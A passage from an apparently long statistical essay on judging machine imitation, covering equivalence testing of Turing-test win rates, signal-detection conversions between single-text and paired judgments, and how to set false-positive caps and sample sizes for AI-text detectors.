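2. Run *n* games and compute the win rate *p* and its 90% interval, *p* ± 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).
3. Pass the imitation only if the whole interval lies between 40% and 60%.

Statisticians call this method two one-sided tests. One test checks whether the data rule out a true win rate of 40% or less, and the other checks whether they rule out 60% or more. Each test uses the 5% level. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so checking the interval is the same as running both tests. The tester doesn't have to correct for running two tests, because the true rate can't be below 40% and above 60% at once. An imitation outside the margin therefore has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

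For GPT-4.5 without the persona, the Prolific data rule out a win rate of 60% or more (P = 0.0008) but not one of 40% or less (P = 0.36). The ordinary test didn't show a difference, and the equivalence test didn't show that any difference is small. Lakens calls such a result undetermined. Either test can succeed or fail regardless of the other, so this is one of four possible outcomes. If a machine won 52% of 5,000 games, for example, its interval would run from 50.8% to 53.2%. The judges would have shown that they can tell it from a person, but the machine would still pass with a margin of ±5 points.

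The burden of proof is now on the machine, so a small sample makes passing harder. With 76 games and a margin of ±10 points, the machine passes only with an exact tie of 38 wins and 38 losses. A machine that matched people perfectly would get that tie about 9% of the time.

### How many trials a margin needs

The number of trials follows from the rule for passing. Suppose the imitation is perfect, so its true win rate is 50%. The standard error of the observed rate is then 0.5/√*n*. The 90% interval fits inside the margin if the observed rate misses 50% by no more than

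margin − z(α) × 0.5/√*n*,

where α is the accepted risk of a false pass and z(α) is the point on the normal curve with a share α above it. Let β be the accepted risk of failing a perfect imitation. The observed rate can miss on either side, so each side gets half of that risk, and the room left has to be at least z(β/2) × 0.5/√*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ (z(α) + z(β/2))² × 0.25 / margin².

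At 5% significance and 90% power (a 90% chance that a perfect imitation passes), both z values are 1.645. The square of their sum is 10.82, so *n* is about 2.71/margin².

| Margin | Trials to show equivalence | Trials for the one-sided version |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 271 | 214 |
| 5 points | 1,082 | 856 |
| 2 points | 6,764 | 5,352 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. The two-party form of the Turing test needs more trials because the tester also has to measure the rate for people. A margin of ±10 points takes about 541 verdicts on the machine and 541 on people. For drug trials, the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires a 95% interval instead of a 90% one, which would raise the number of trials needed here from 1,082 to about 1,300.

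These figures assume a perfect imitation, which is rare. If the true win rate is 52%, a test with 1,082 games and a margin of ±5 points passes the machine about 63% of the time, well short of the planned 90%. *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator, has a general formula that allows for imperfect imitation and gives about 3,000 games for a 52% machine. If the true rate is exactly at the margin, the chance of a pass stays at about 5% however many games are played.

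### The one-sided version

Under Giunti's criterion, a machine may win more than half of its games, so only the lower limit matters. The test becomes a non-inferiority test, which aims to show that the machine is not worse than a person by more than the margin. The machine passes if the lower end of its 90% interval is above 50% minus the margin. A perfect imitation can now fail on only one side, so z(β) replaces z(β/2) in the formula, which gives the smaller numbers in the right-hand column of the table.

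The reduction in games is much larger if the machine beats people. With a margin of 5 points and a true win rate of 60%, about 90 games are enough for 90% power. The same machine would almost never pass an equivalence test with that margin, and more games would make it even less likely to pass.

### The Turing test results under each rule

Jones and Bergen published the wins and losses for every system, so anyone can apply the other rules to their data. The table below uses a margin of ±10 points for equivalence and 5 points for non-inferiority. "Undecided" means the interval lies partly inside 40–60% and partly outside.

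| System and judges | Win rate | 90% interval | Null-result rule | Interval against 40–60% | Non-inferiority |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona, Prolific | 75.5% | 69.7–81.3% | Pass | Above | Pass |
| GPT-4.5, persona, undergraduates | 69.2% | 61.8–76.5% | Pass | Above | Pass |
| Llama, persona, Prolific | 64.7% | 58.1–71.4% | Pass | Undecided | Pass |
| Llama, persona, undergraduates | 45.4% | 37.5–53.3% | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
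| Llama, no persona, Prolific | 47.1% | 37.3–57.0% | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
| GPT-4.5, no persona, Prolific | 42.1% | 32.8–51.4% | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
| GPT-4.5, no persona, undergraduates | 27.7% | 18.6–36.8% | Fail | Below | Fail |
| Llama, no persona, undergraduates | 26.4% | 16.5–36.4% | Fail | Below | Fail |
| GPT-5, persona, 15 minutes | 59.3% | 52.7–65.9% | Pass | Undecided | Pass |
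| Llama, persona, 15 minutes | 55.6% | 49.0–62.3% | Pass | Undecided | Pass |

Eight of the ten results pass the null-result rule, five pass the non-inferiority test, and none shows equivalence, even with a generous margin of ±10 points. GPT-4.5 with the persona fails to show equivalence because it was chosen too often. The undecided results are mostly due to the small size of the experiments. With the 108 games that Llama played against the undergraduates, even a perfect imitation would show equivalence only a little more than a third of the time.

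Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their main criterion requires confirming a null result. Their claim that GPT-4.5 with the persona passes in the one-sided sense is still secure, because it rests on a significant lead over people, not on a null result. Their claim that judges could not distinguish Llama from a person is weaker, at least for the undergraduates, whose results are compatible with picking the person 62% of the time.

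The intervals treat all games as independent, although each judge played four games in the short experiments and two in the long one. In the short experiments, this repetition matters less than the number of games suggests, because each judge met each model with the persona only once. But the human witnesses also played several games, so one dull or charming witness could affect more than one game in the same row. Intervals that accounted for this repetition would probably be somewhat wider than those in the table.

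### What pooling hides

The gap between Llama's 45% among the undergraduates and 65% among the Prolific participants is too large to attribute to luck (P = 0.002), so the overall rate of 56% describes neither group. That average also depends on how many games each group played. If undergraduates had judged three-quarters of the games, the same two rates would have averaged 50.2%. With 1,100 games split that way, Llama would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of ±5 points, even though it beat real people nearly two to one among the Prolific participants.

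The remedy is to test each group separately and require the imitation to pass in all of them. This does not raise the risk of a false pass, because an imitation that is outside the margin in any group can pass overall only by passing that group's test by luck. It does require more trials, since each group needs the full number.

### Bayesian and sequential alternatives

When an interval is only partly inside the margin, the tester has no verdict, but a Bayesian analysis can still give the probability that the true win rate is inside it. GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games without the persona. If the tester first treats every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on that result, the probability that the true rate is between 40% and 60% is about 65%. The tester can also set a pass mark, such as requiring the central 90% of the updated distribution to lie inside the margin. *Equivalence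 Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, describes a version of this method called the "region of practical equivalence". With vague starting assumptions, the method nearly always agrees with the equivalence test. It can do better when the tester has reliable earlier evidence to include in those assumptions, but a developer who is already confident in the product can also build in that confidence.

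A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The result depends heavily on which alternative is compared with guessing. For the same 76 games, if the alternative is that any win rate is equally likely, the data favour guessing by 2.7 to 1, because most of those win rates predict the result badly. If the alternative is a win rate between 30% and 50%, the data favour the alternative by 1.6 to 1. Both are weak evidence. Lakens and colleagues treat the choice of alternative as a scientific one that researchers have to justify, and a tester who wants to claim a pass should make it in advance, just like the choice of a margin.

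Sequential designs are meant to save trials. But a tester who recalculates the 90% interval after every game, and stops as soon as it falls inside the margin, gives a bad imitation many chances to pass by luck. The tester can avoid this by planning a small number of looks and dividing the 5% risk of a false pass among them. With two looks and a margin of ±5 points, the tester could use a 95% interval after 650 games and again after 1,300. A perfect imitation would pass at the first look 44% of the time and need about 1,010 games on average, compared with 1,082 in the fixed design. Stopping early to fail an imitation does not increase the risk of a false pass. After 100 games at its actual win rate, GPT-4.5 with the persona would already have been far above a limit of 55%.

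### What a positive control can show

An equivalence test guards against small samples, but a machine can still pass because the judges are careless. Suppose attentive judges would choose the machine in 36% of games, but half of the judges click at random. The machine's win rate would rise to 43%. In 1,000 games the 90% interval would run from about 40.4% to 45.6%, so the machine would pass with a margin of ±10 points around 50%, even though 36% is outside that margin. Running more games would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 43%.

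Carelessness in an experiment makes a difference harder to find. This gives researchers who hope to find one a reason to be careful, but it helps researchers who hope to show equivalence. Drug regulators therefore ask whether a trial has assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if one exists. EMA warns that a trial without it makes treatments look more alike than they are. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) accepts a finding of non-inferiority as evidence of a drug's effectiveness only if the trial could have distinguished effective treatments from less effective or ineffective ones.

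One direct check is to include a positive control, an item known to be distinguishable. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, which judges chose in only 23% of games. But judges who click at random choose ELIZA half of the time, so up to 46% of the verdicts could still have been random clicks. In the 15-minute games, where ELIZA won 17%, the limit is about 34%. The real shares are probably lower, since some judges gave reasons for preferring ELIZA.

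ELIZA also differs very obviously from a person. If judges chose a machine as rarely as the Prolific participants chose ELIZA, they would do significantly better than chance in more than 99% of 76-game tests. If the machine's true win rate were 45%, they would do so in only about 20% of them. Detecting ELIZA therefore shows that judges notice some differences, but it is weak evidence that the test would have caught a modern model with a slight but consistent fault.

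A more useful control would have an expected win rate that differs from 50% by about the margin. One way to make one is to have ELIZA play in a fifth of the control games and a second person take its place in the rest. The expected win rate is then 0.2 × 23% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 45%. A test that can't tell this mixture from 50% has too few games for a margin of ±5 points. But the mixture mainly checks the number of games. Judges who spot ELIZA at once might miss a slight fault present in every conversation, so it would be better to also include a control with that kind of fault, such as a recent model that other judges have detected slightly but reliably more often than chance.

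### How to choose the margin

The calculation works with any margin, so a pass is only as convincing as the reason for choosing that margin. Developers have to choose it before they see the data, because afterwards they could probably find an argument for a margin that gives a pass. For example, Llama's interval in the 15-minute games, 49.0% to 62.3%, fails with a margin of ±10 points but would pass with ±13.

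The best reason is the harm that an undetected difference could do, which a tester can sometimes calculate. For example, a company might test its customer-service software on simulated complaints and want the error rate to be within 4 points of the rate on real ones. A judge could run the software on each complaint and answer "simulated" whenever it made an error. If the error rate were 4 points higher on simulated complaints, that judge would be right 52% of the time in a single-item test with equal numbers of each type. So if no judge can do better than 52%, the error rates differ by at most 4 points. The company therefore needs a margin of ±2 points and about 6,764 trials. It also needs a judge close to the best possible, because a weak judge could score 50% even if the simulated complaints were very different from the real ones.

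Another approach is to base the margin on how much real items differ from one another. Suppose judges can tell the messages of students at one university from those at another 55% of the time. A machine meant to write like a student in general hardly needs to be closer to either group than the groups are to each other, so ±5 points would be a reasonable margin. A margin based on individuals is harder to defend, because a machine could match one unusually convincing person and still be easy to recognise.

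The positive controls also limit how small the margin can be. If the smallest known difference the judges detected was 12 points, the test gives no direct evidence that they would have noticed one of 5 points, however many games they played. The tester can then use a wider margin or find a subtler control.

When there is no better basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the researchers have the resources to detect. A tester who can pay for 100 games and accepts 80% power would get a margin of about ±15 percentage points. This margin openly reflects the budget, but a pass would not rule out judges who pick the right answer nearly 65% of the time, and few people would call that indistinguishable.

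Someone repeating an earlier experiment can base the margin on that experiment's sample size. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposes using the difference that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, because the study could not have reliably found anything smaller. For Restrepo Echavarría's ten trials, that corresponds to judges who are right about 79% of the time. If a larger experiment with GPT-4 ruled out an accuracy that high, it would undermine the original finding. But this margin is far too wide to certify an imitation, because the judges could still be right 70% of the time.

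## How does the form of the question change the score?

A pass mark such as "judges may be right at most 70% of the time" is incomplete without a description of what the judges see, because the same difference between human and machine texts produces a different percentage when judges read a single text than when they compare two.

If the two kinds of text are one standard deviation apart as the judge perceives them (d′ = 1), a judge with no bias towards either answer will be right about 69% of the time on single texts and 76% on pairs. In a triangle test, where the judge picks which of three texts is a different kind from the other two, the same judge will be right about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

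### Where the three figures come from

All three figures come from the equal-variance normal model, the simplest model in signal detection theory. In this model, the judge's impression of each text is a single number, higher for texts that seem more machine-like. These numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for human texts, and the same distribution shifted up by d′ for machine texts. Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x.

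For single texts:

1. The judge answers "machine" when the impression is above some cut-off. With equal numbers of each kind, the best cut-off is d′/2, where the two curves cross.
2. A human text falls below this cut-off with probability Φ(d′/2).
3. The cut-off is also d′/2 below the machine mean, so a machine text falls above it with the same probability.

The accuracy is therefore Φ(d′/2), and Φ(0.5) is 69.1%.

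For pairs:

1. The judge calls the text with the higher impression the machine's, and is right when the machine impression minus the human impression is above zero.
2. This difference has mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2.
3. It is above zero with probability Φ(d′/√2), and Φ(0.707) is 76.0%.

Pairs are easier to judge than single texts because they contain twice as much evidence, but this advantage can disappear if the judge has to split a fixed reading time between the two texts. When evidence builds up in independent pieces, halving the reading time for each text divides d′ by √2, and paired accuracy falls to Φ(d′/2), the same as for a single text read for the full time.

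In the triangle test, the judge doesn't know whether the odd text is human or machine, so looking for the most machine-like text doesn't work. The judge has to find the two most similar impressions and pick the text left over. Working through the geometry gives an accuracy of

1 − (2/π) ∫ exp(−d′²/(12 cos²θ)) dθ, with θ running from 0 to π/3.

A judge asked to pick the odd one out of three texts is right 1/3 of the time when d′ is 0 and 41.8% of the time when d′ is 1. The low score at d′ = 1 is mostly due to the instruction. If the judge knew that exactly one of the three texts came from a machine, picking the most machine-like one would be right 63% of the time at the same d′.

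### Turing's 70% is two different standards

Inverting the formulas gives d′ = √2 × z(*p*) for an accuracy of *p* in a paired test and d′ = 2 × z(*p*) in a single-item test. For Turing's 70%, z is 0.524, so d′ is 0.74 in the paired test and 1.05 in the single-item test.

Turing's forecast was about the three-party form, in which the interrogator questions both a machine and a human. A machine that judges caught in 70% of those games would be caught 64% of the time in a two-party test. Using 70% as the threshold in a two-party test therefore makes the test easier. It would pass machines that judges would catch in 77% of three-party games, which is how often they caught ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's short three-party games.

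ELIZA also allows a rough check of the model, because it took part in both forms. In the 2024 two-party test, judges called ELIZA human 22% of the time and people human 67% of the time, which gives a d′ of 1.21. The model then predicts that judges would pick the person over ELIZA in 80% of pairs. They did so in 77% of 133 games, which is well within sampling error of the prediction. Those judges also had only five minutes for both conversations, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat.

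The model is less accurate for the synthetic faces that untrained volunteers tended to mistake for real ones. Given the volunteers' d′ of about −0.48 on single faces, it predicts that they would identify the synthetic face in 37% of pairs, but they identified it in 42%.

### Where the normal model fails

In the model, every machine text is shifted by the same amount on average, with the same spread. Real imitations may have occasional giveaways instead. Suppose 40% of machine texts contain an unmistakable machine phrase and the rest are exactly like human texts. On single texts, the judge answers "machine" only if the phrase appears, and so correctly labels 40% of machine texts and all human ones, or 70% overall. On pairs, the judge is certain in 40% of cases and guesses in the rest, which also gives 70%, so pairing does not raise the score in this case.

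Now suppose that 40% of machine texts and 40% of human texts have giveaways. Single-text accuracy is still 70%, because the judge is certain about 40% of texts and guesses on the others. In a pair, though, a giveaway in one text also identifies the other, so the judge guesses only in the 36% of pairs where neither text has one. Paired accuracy rises to 82%.

These two cases are the extremes. If a judge makes the best use of the evidence and has a single-text accuracy of *a*, their paired accuracy can be anywhere from *a* to 1 − 2(1 − *a*)², depending on the distributions. When *a* is 70%, that range is 70% to 82%, and the normal model gives 77%.

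Unequal spreads cause another problem. A language model may write consistently average prose, while people vary more. Suppose human and machine texts have the same mean impression, but human texts have twice the standard deviation. Choosing the more machine-like text in each pair is then right only 50% of the time. A judge who realised that machine texts cluster in the middle could answer "machine" for anything close to average and be right on 66% of single texts. Given pairs, the same judge could choose the text closer to average and be right 70% of the time.

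### Why AUROC is a score on pairs

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, equals the accuracy of an unbiased judge in a paired test. This result, called the area theorem, doesn't require normal distributions.

The ROC curve plots a detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves. When the threshold is set at a particular human text's score, the true-positive rate is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than that human text. Each human text accounts for an equal step along the false-positive axis, so the area under the curve is the average of these rates over all human texts, which is the chance that a random machine text outscores a random human one. A judge who is shown one text of each kind and always picks the higher-scoring one as the machine's is right that often, if ties count as half.

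An AUROC of 0.90 means that the detector would correctly sort 90% of random pairs containing one human text and one AI text. A teacher with a single essay has no such pair and needs a threshold instead. AUROC doesn't measure whether the detector's threshold is good.

PAN, a series of shared tasks on text forensics at the CLEF conference, runs each team's software on the same hidden texts. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.989 on single texts but an accuracy of only 79.7%. Under the normal model, a detector with that AUROC and a well-placed threshold would be about 95% accurate on equal numbers of human and AI texts. An uninformative baseline scored 74.9%, and its results match those of a program that calls every text AI-written when three-quarters of them are. The detector's other scores imply that it flagged about 73% of the AI texts and almost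 no human ones, so it ranked the texts very well but its threshold was too high.

In a more extreme case, one configuration in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) had an AUROC of 0.880 but an accuracy of 47.5%, far below the no-information baseline. It seems to have flagged only about 30% of the AI texts.

AUROC and accuracy can move in opposite directions. When Thorat recalibrated another detector, its AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.993 on the main 2026 test, while its accuracy rose from 94.1% to 96.2%. On a separate set of texts that other teams had written to fool detectors, the same recalibration raised AUROC from 0.927 to 0.943 and lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 84.4%.

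The theorem also assumes that the two texts in a pair are drawn at random. Testers often match them instead, for example by pairing two articles about the same event. If the topic affects both impressions equally, its effect cancels out in the comparison. With d′ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two impressions, paired accuracy rises from 76% to 84%, while AUROC over random pairs stays at 0.76.

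### What pairing fixes and what it adds

Asking judges to pick the machine text from a pair removes response bias, a judge's general leaning towards one answer. Suppose a cautious judge with a d′ of 1 answers "machine" only when the impression is at least 2. This judge catches 16% of machine texts and wrongly flags 2% of human texts. The resulting accuracy is 57%, which would make an imitation look nearly perfect. On pairs, the same judge would be right 76% of the time, because caution doesn't affect which of two texts seems more machine-like. If only single-item data are available, d′ can be calculated from the rates of correct and wrong "machine" answers, and it still comes out at 1.

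A paired test also fixes the base rate at one half, and judges know that exactly one text in each pair comes from a machine. In a single-item test, judges may make their own assumptions about how many of the texts come from machines, and those assumptions change their answers.

But pairing introduces position bias, a preference for the item on the left or the one shown first. Language models also show this bias when they act as judges. Suppose the text on the left always seems one standard deviation more machine-like than it would on the right. With d′ = 1, the judge is right 92% of the time when the machine text is on the left and 50% when it is on the right, which averages to 71% instead of 76%. Randomising the order keeps the score for guessing at 50% but doesn't recover the five points lost to bias, so the imitation still looks better than it is.

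Testers should therefore record accuracy separately for each position. Averaging the two z-values, here 1.41 and 0, gives 0.71, which converts back to an unbiased accuracy of 76%. If the judge is a program, the tester can instead run each pair in both orders and average the scores. In *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) describe a team that used both orders for a different reason, to make up for its models cutting off long documents.

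Pairing also forces judges to choose when both items look alike. An accuracy of 60% could come from judges who are certain in a fifth of pairs and guess in the rest, or from judges with a slight advantage in every pair. In the first case, a developer might need to fix a few terrible outputs; in the second, the style of all of them. Asking judges how confident they are after each choice helps separate the two cases. Letting them answer "can't tell" is riskier, because cautious judges will use that option more often, which reintroduces response bias.

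### From pairs to single texts at PAN

PAN changed formats after one year. For the 2024 task, Bevendorff and colleagues gave each program two texts and guaranteed that a person had written exactly one of them. They ranked seven possible formats by difficulty and chose to start with this one, the easiest. The hardest was a single text on its own. The formats in between included pairs in which the texts might both be by machines.

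The easy format was too easy for the best programs. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, report that the 2024 task was less challenging than the organisers expected, so they switched to single texts, which they also considered more realistic. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) kept the single-text format but had language models mimic particular human authors.

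Each year's main score is the mean of five measures, including AUROC and accuracy. The table gives the best team's score and the score of a simple baseline that uses text compression.

| Test | Format | Best team | Compression baseline |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2024, all 70 test sets | Pairs | 0.924 | 0.544 |
| 2024, main test set | Pairs | 0.995 | 0.718 |
| 2025 | Single texts | 0.989 | 0.790 |
| 2026 | Single texts | 0.975 | 0.814 |

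The baseline scored higher after the move to single texts, supposedly the harder format, but the test and its scoring also changed, so we can't conclude that single texts are easier. The 2025 test had newer language models, added essays and nineteenth-century fiction to the news articles, and used different methods to disguise the texts. The 2024 scores also include a deduction of half a standard deviation for inconsistent performance that was dropped in 2025.

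The mix of texts also changed, which raised the score a program can get without skill. In 2024, a program that always chose the text on the right would have averaged about 0.54 before the deduction. In 2025, one team's program flagged every human text as AI-written and still scored 0.870, because most of the texts were by AI. In 2026, the no-skill baseline scored 0.728.

Scores can also change when the format stays the same. The winning program from 2025 scored 0.989 that year and 0.968 as a baseline in 2026.

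Even the AUROC figures from the two formats can't be compared directly. In 2024, programs gave one score per pair, so AUROC measured how well that score separated pairs with the human text on the left from pairs with it on the right. Under the normal model, this equals Φ(d′), or 0.84 when d′ is 1. The same detector would have an AUROC of 0.76 on single texts.

Comparing the formats directly would be fairly easy. According to Bevendorff and colleagues, most of the 2024 programs scored each text separately and then compared the two scores. The organisers could use those separate scores to calculate each program's accuracy on single texts and on pairs, using the same texts. The 2025 test reused 545 of the 2024 news texts one at a time, but the programs and training data were also different, so comparing the two years' results doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

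### Converting a pass mark

Multiplying the z-value of a single-item pass mark by √2 and applying Φ gives the equivalent paired pass mark. Dividing by √2 instead converts a paired pass mark to a single-item one. For example, a paired pass mark of 60% is equivalent to a single-item pass mark of 57%.

Equivalence margins need the same conversion. A margin of ±5 points on pairs corresponds to about ±3.5 points on single texts. With an unbiased judge, the smaller margin needs about 2,160 trials instead of 1,082. Each trial uses one text instead of two, so the judges read about the same number of texts in total.

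The table converts accuracies, assuming an unbiased judge and equal numbers of each kind. The range in the fourth column assumes an ideal judge and holds for any pair of distributions, so a tester who doubts the normal model can use the lower end of that range as a strict pass mark.

| Single-item accuracy | d′ | Paired accuracy, normal model | Paired accuracy, possible range | Triangle test, normal model |
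|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 55% | 0.25 | 57.1% | 55–59.5% | 33.9% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 64.0% | 60–68% | 35.6% |
| 65% | 0.77 | 70.7% | 65–75.5% | 38.5% |
| 70% | 1.05 | 77.1% | 70–82% | 42.6% |
| 75% | 1.35 | 83.0% | 75–87.5% | 47.8% |

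## What pass mark should an AI-text detector meet?

The conversions between single texts and pairs assume that machines wrote half of the texts. A teacher or editor who runs a detector can't assume this, and wants to know how likely a flagged text is to be machine-written. That probability depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all checked texts that machines wrote.

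### How many flags are right?

Call the base rate π, the true-positive rate *t* and the false-positive rate *f*. Machine-written texts that the detector flags make up π*t* of all texts, and human texts that it flags make up (1 − π)*f*. The share of flagged texts that are truly machine-written is therefore

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

Take a detector that flags 90% of machine texts and 1% of human ones. For 10,000 texts, the results are:

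| Base rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but in the last one, eleven out of twelve flagged writers are innocent.

The formula is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by *t*/*f*, which is 90 for this detector. At a base rate of 1 in 100, odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99. Halving the false-positive rate doubles the odds after a flag, while raising the true-positive rate from 90% to 100% increases them by only a ninth.

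By OpenAI's own figures, its 2023 classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and flagged 9% of human-written ones, a ratio of less than 3. Its flags would have been right 74% of the time if half the texts were AI-written, but only 24% of the time if one in ten were. OpenAI withdrew the classifier the same year.

### Why accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor pass mark

A detector that catches 90% of machine texts and flags 1% of human ones is 94.5% accurate on equal numbers of each. A detector that catches 99% and flags 10% has the same accuracy. If 1 in 10 texts is machine-written, 91% of the first detector's flags are right, compared with 52% of the second's.

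Rankings by accuracy hide this difference. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares seven detectors by accuracy at a fixed threshold. The commercial detector Originality.ai ties with the open-source ImBD at 89.7%. But Originality.ai has higher rates of both detection and false alarms, so someone who plans to accuse people should not treat the two as equals.

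AUROC, the accuracy on random pairs, has a similar weakness because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. *MELD* (2026) reports results on RAID, a large benchmark that includes texts altered to fool detectors. Grammarly's detector has a slightly higher AUROC than MELD, 0.9987 against 0.9982. But when both flag 1% of human texts, Grammarly's misses 1.8% of the AI texts and MELD misses 0.8%. An older detector, RADAR, has an AUROC of 0.82 and catches 43% of AI texts at the same false-positive rate.

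### Capping false alarms first

A better method is to fix the tolerable false-positive rate and then measure how much machine text the detector still catches. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call this limit a policy cap. Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* explains that the institution first chooses the highest rate of false accusations it will accept, which determines the score above which the detector flags a text. The cap means the same thing for every detector, whereas a score of 0.7 may mean different things in different products.

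Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. They also had four language models each write a matching set of 1,992 passages. The table gives the error rates when each detector flags passages that score 0.5 or more.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
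| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa misses the fewest AI passages from some models, but only because it flags nearly everything as AI-written. With a cap on its false-positive rate, it missed most of the AI passages. When Jabarian and Imas set the cap at 0.5%, only Pangram met it without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. GPTZero's false-positive rate stayed at 0.7% whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, so getting below 0.5% would take an extreme threshold.

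These results probably overstate the detectors' performance, because Jabarian and Imas chose the capped thresholds on the same passages they used for scoring. Their strictest cap, 0.01%, is also too low for their sample to measure. One false alarm in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, so a detector could meet this cap only by raising no false alarms.

### How many human texts does it take to certify a low rate?

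If a detector's true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent human texts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest rate left is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

Zero false positives in 300 human texts shows only that the false positive rate is below about 1%. Zero in 1,992 lowers that limit to 0.15%, which is still fifteen times Jabarian and Imas's strictest cap. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero because neither flagged any of 200 human texts, but the true rates could be as high as 1.5%. If 1 in 100 texts were AI-written, a detector with a 1.5% false positive rate that caught every AI text would still be wrong in six out of ten flags.

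An institution can calculate the highest acceptable false-positive rate from the share of flags that must be correct. If that share is *s*, the false-positive rate can be at most *t* × π/(1 − π) × (1 − *s*)/*s*, where *t* is the share of machine texts that the detector catches and π is the share of all texts that are machine-written. The table assumes that *t* is 90% and *s* is 95%.

| Base rate | Highest tolerable false-positive rate | Human texts needed, with no false alarms |
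|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 4.7% | 62 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.53% | 568 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.048% | 6,260 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0047% | about 63,200 |

Good detectors will often fail a test that allows no false alarms. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of passing such a test on 300 texts. To give it a 90% chance of passing a 1% cap, the tester needs about 2,550 texts and can allow up to 17 false alarms.

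Texts by the same person are not independent, which weakens the evidence further. In June 2026, Epoch AI ran three detectors on 495 passages by 99 authors, five from each, all written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. If the passages were independent, that would put the false positive rate below 0.6%. But if a detector tends to flag all of an author's work or none of it, the effective sample size is 99 and the upper limit rises to 3%.

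A detector with a low average false-positive rate can also do badly on one kind of writing. Originality.ai flagged 19 of the 495 passages, or 4%, but 16 of those were among the 165 passages of fiction. A publisher of novels should expect a false-positive rate of about 10%, so the cap should apply to each kind of writing separately.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested Pangram on a much larger sample of 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%. This is strong evidence about edited scientific abstracts but weak evidence about student essays.

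### How much machine text do detectors catch?

Nakajima and Mizuno also had 23 language models rewrite abstracts from the same journal. The models were released between June 2023 and August 2026, and each condensed an abstract into key points, then expanded them into a new abstract. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23. GPT-5's rewrites were among the easiest to catch, so Pangram did not simply get worse with newer models.

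To find out why detection fails, the researchers trained their own detectors, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually caught most rewrites by its next one. The two big exceptions were GPT-5, with 27% of rewrites caught, and Muse-Glimmer, with 4%. Their vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Training on newer models didn't solve the problem either, because detectors trained on GPT-5.6 caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites. A true-positive rate should therefore be reported with a date and a list of models.

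An institution could run a separate detector for each model and act on any flag. In testing, this caught nearly all the AI text, but the 23 detectors together flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, even though each alone flagged only 1%. The cap on false flags therefore has to apply to the whole procedure, including any extra checks a suspicious reader might run.

A low true-positive rate makes a detector less reliable mainly on the texts it doesn't flag. Suppose a detector catches only 20% of machine texts, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer, and has a false-positive rate of 0.02%, the observed 1 in 5,000. If 1 in 100 texts is machine-written, 91% of its flags are right. With a false-positive rate of 0.11%, the top of the interval, only 65% are right, which is why the size of the human sample matters so much. But if half of all texts were machine-written, an unflagged text would still have a 44%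 chance of being machine-written.

How often detectors miss AI text also depends on how people prompt the model. Epoch AI used a short, plain prompt to ask three models from 2026 for passages on given topics, and each of the three detectors missed at most 2 of 297. When it showed the models five passages by a real author and asked them to imitate the style, the detectors each missed between 10% and 18% of the passages overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

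### NIST's contest between writers and detectors

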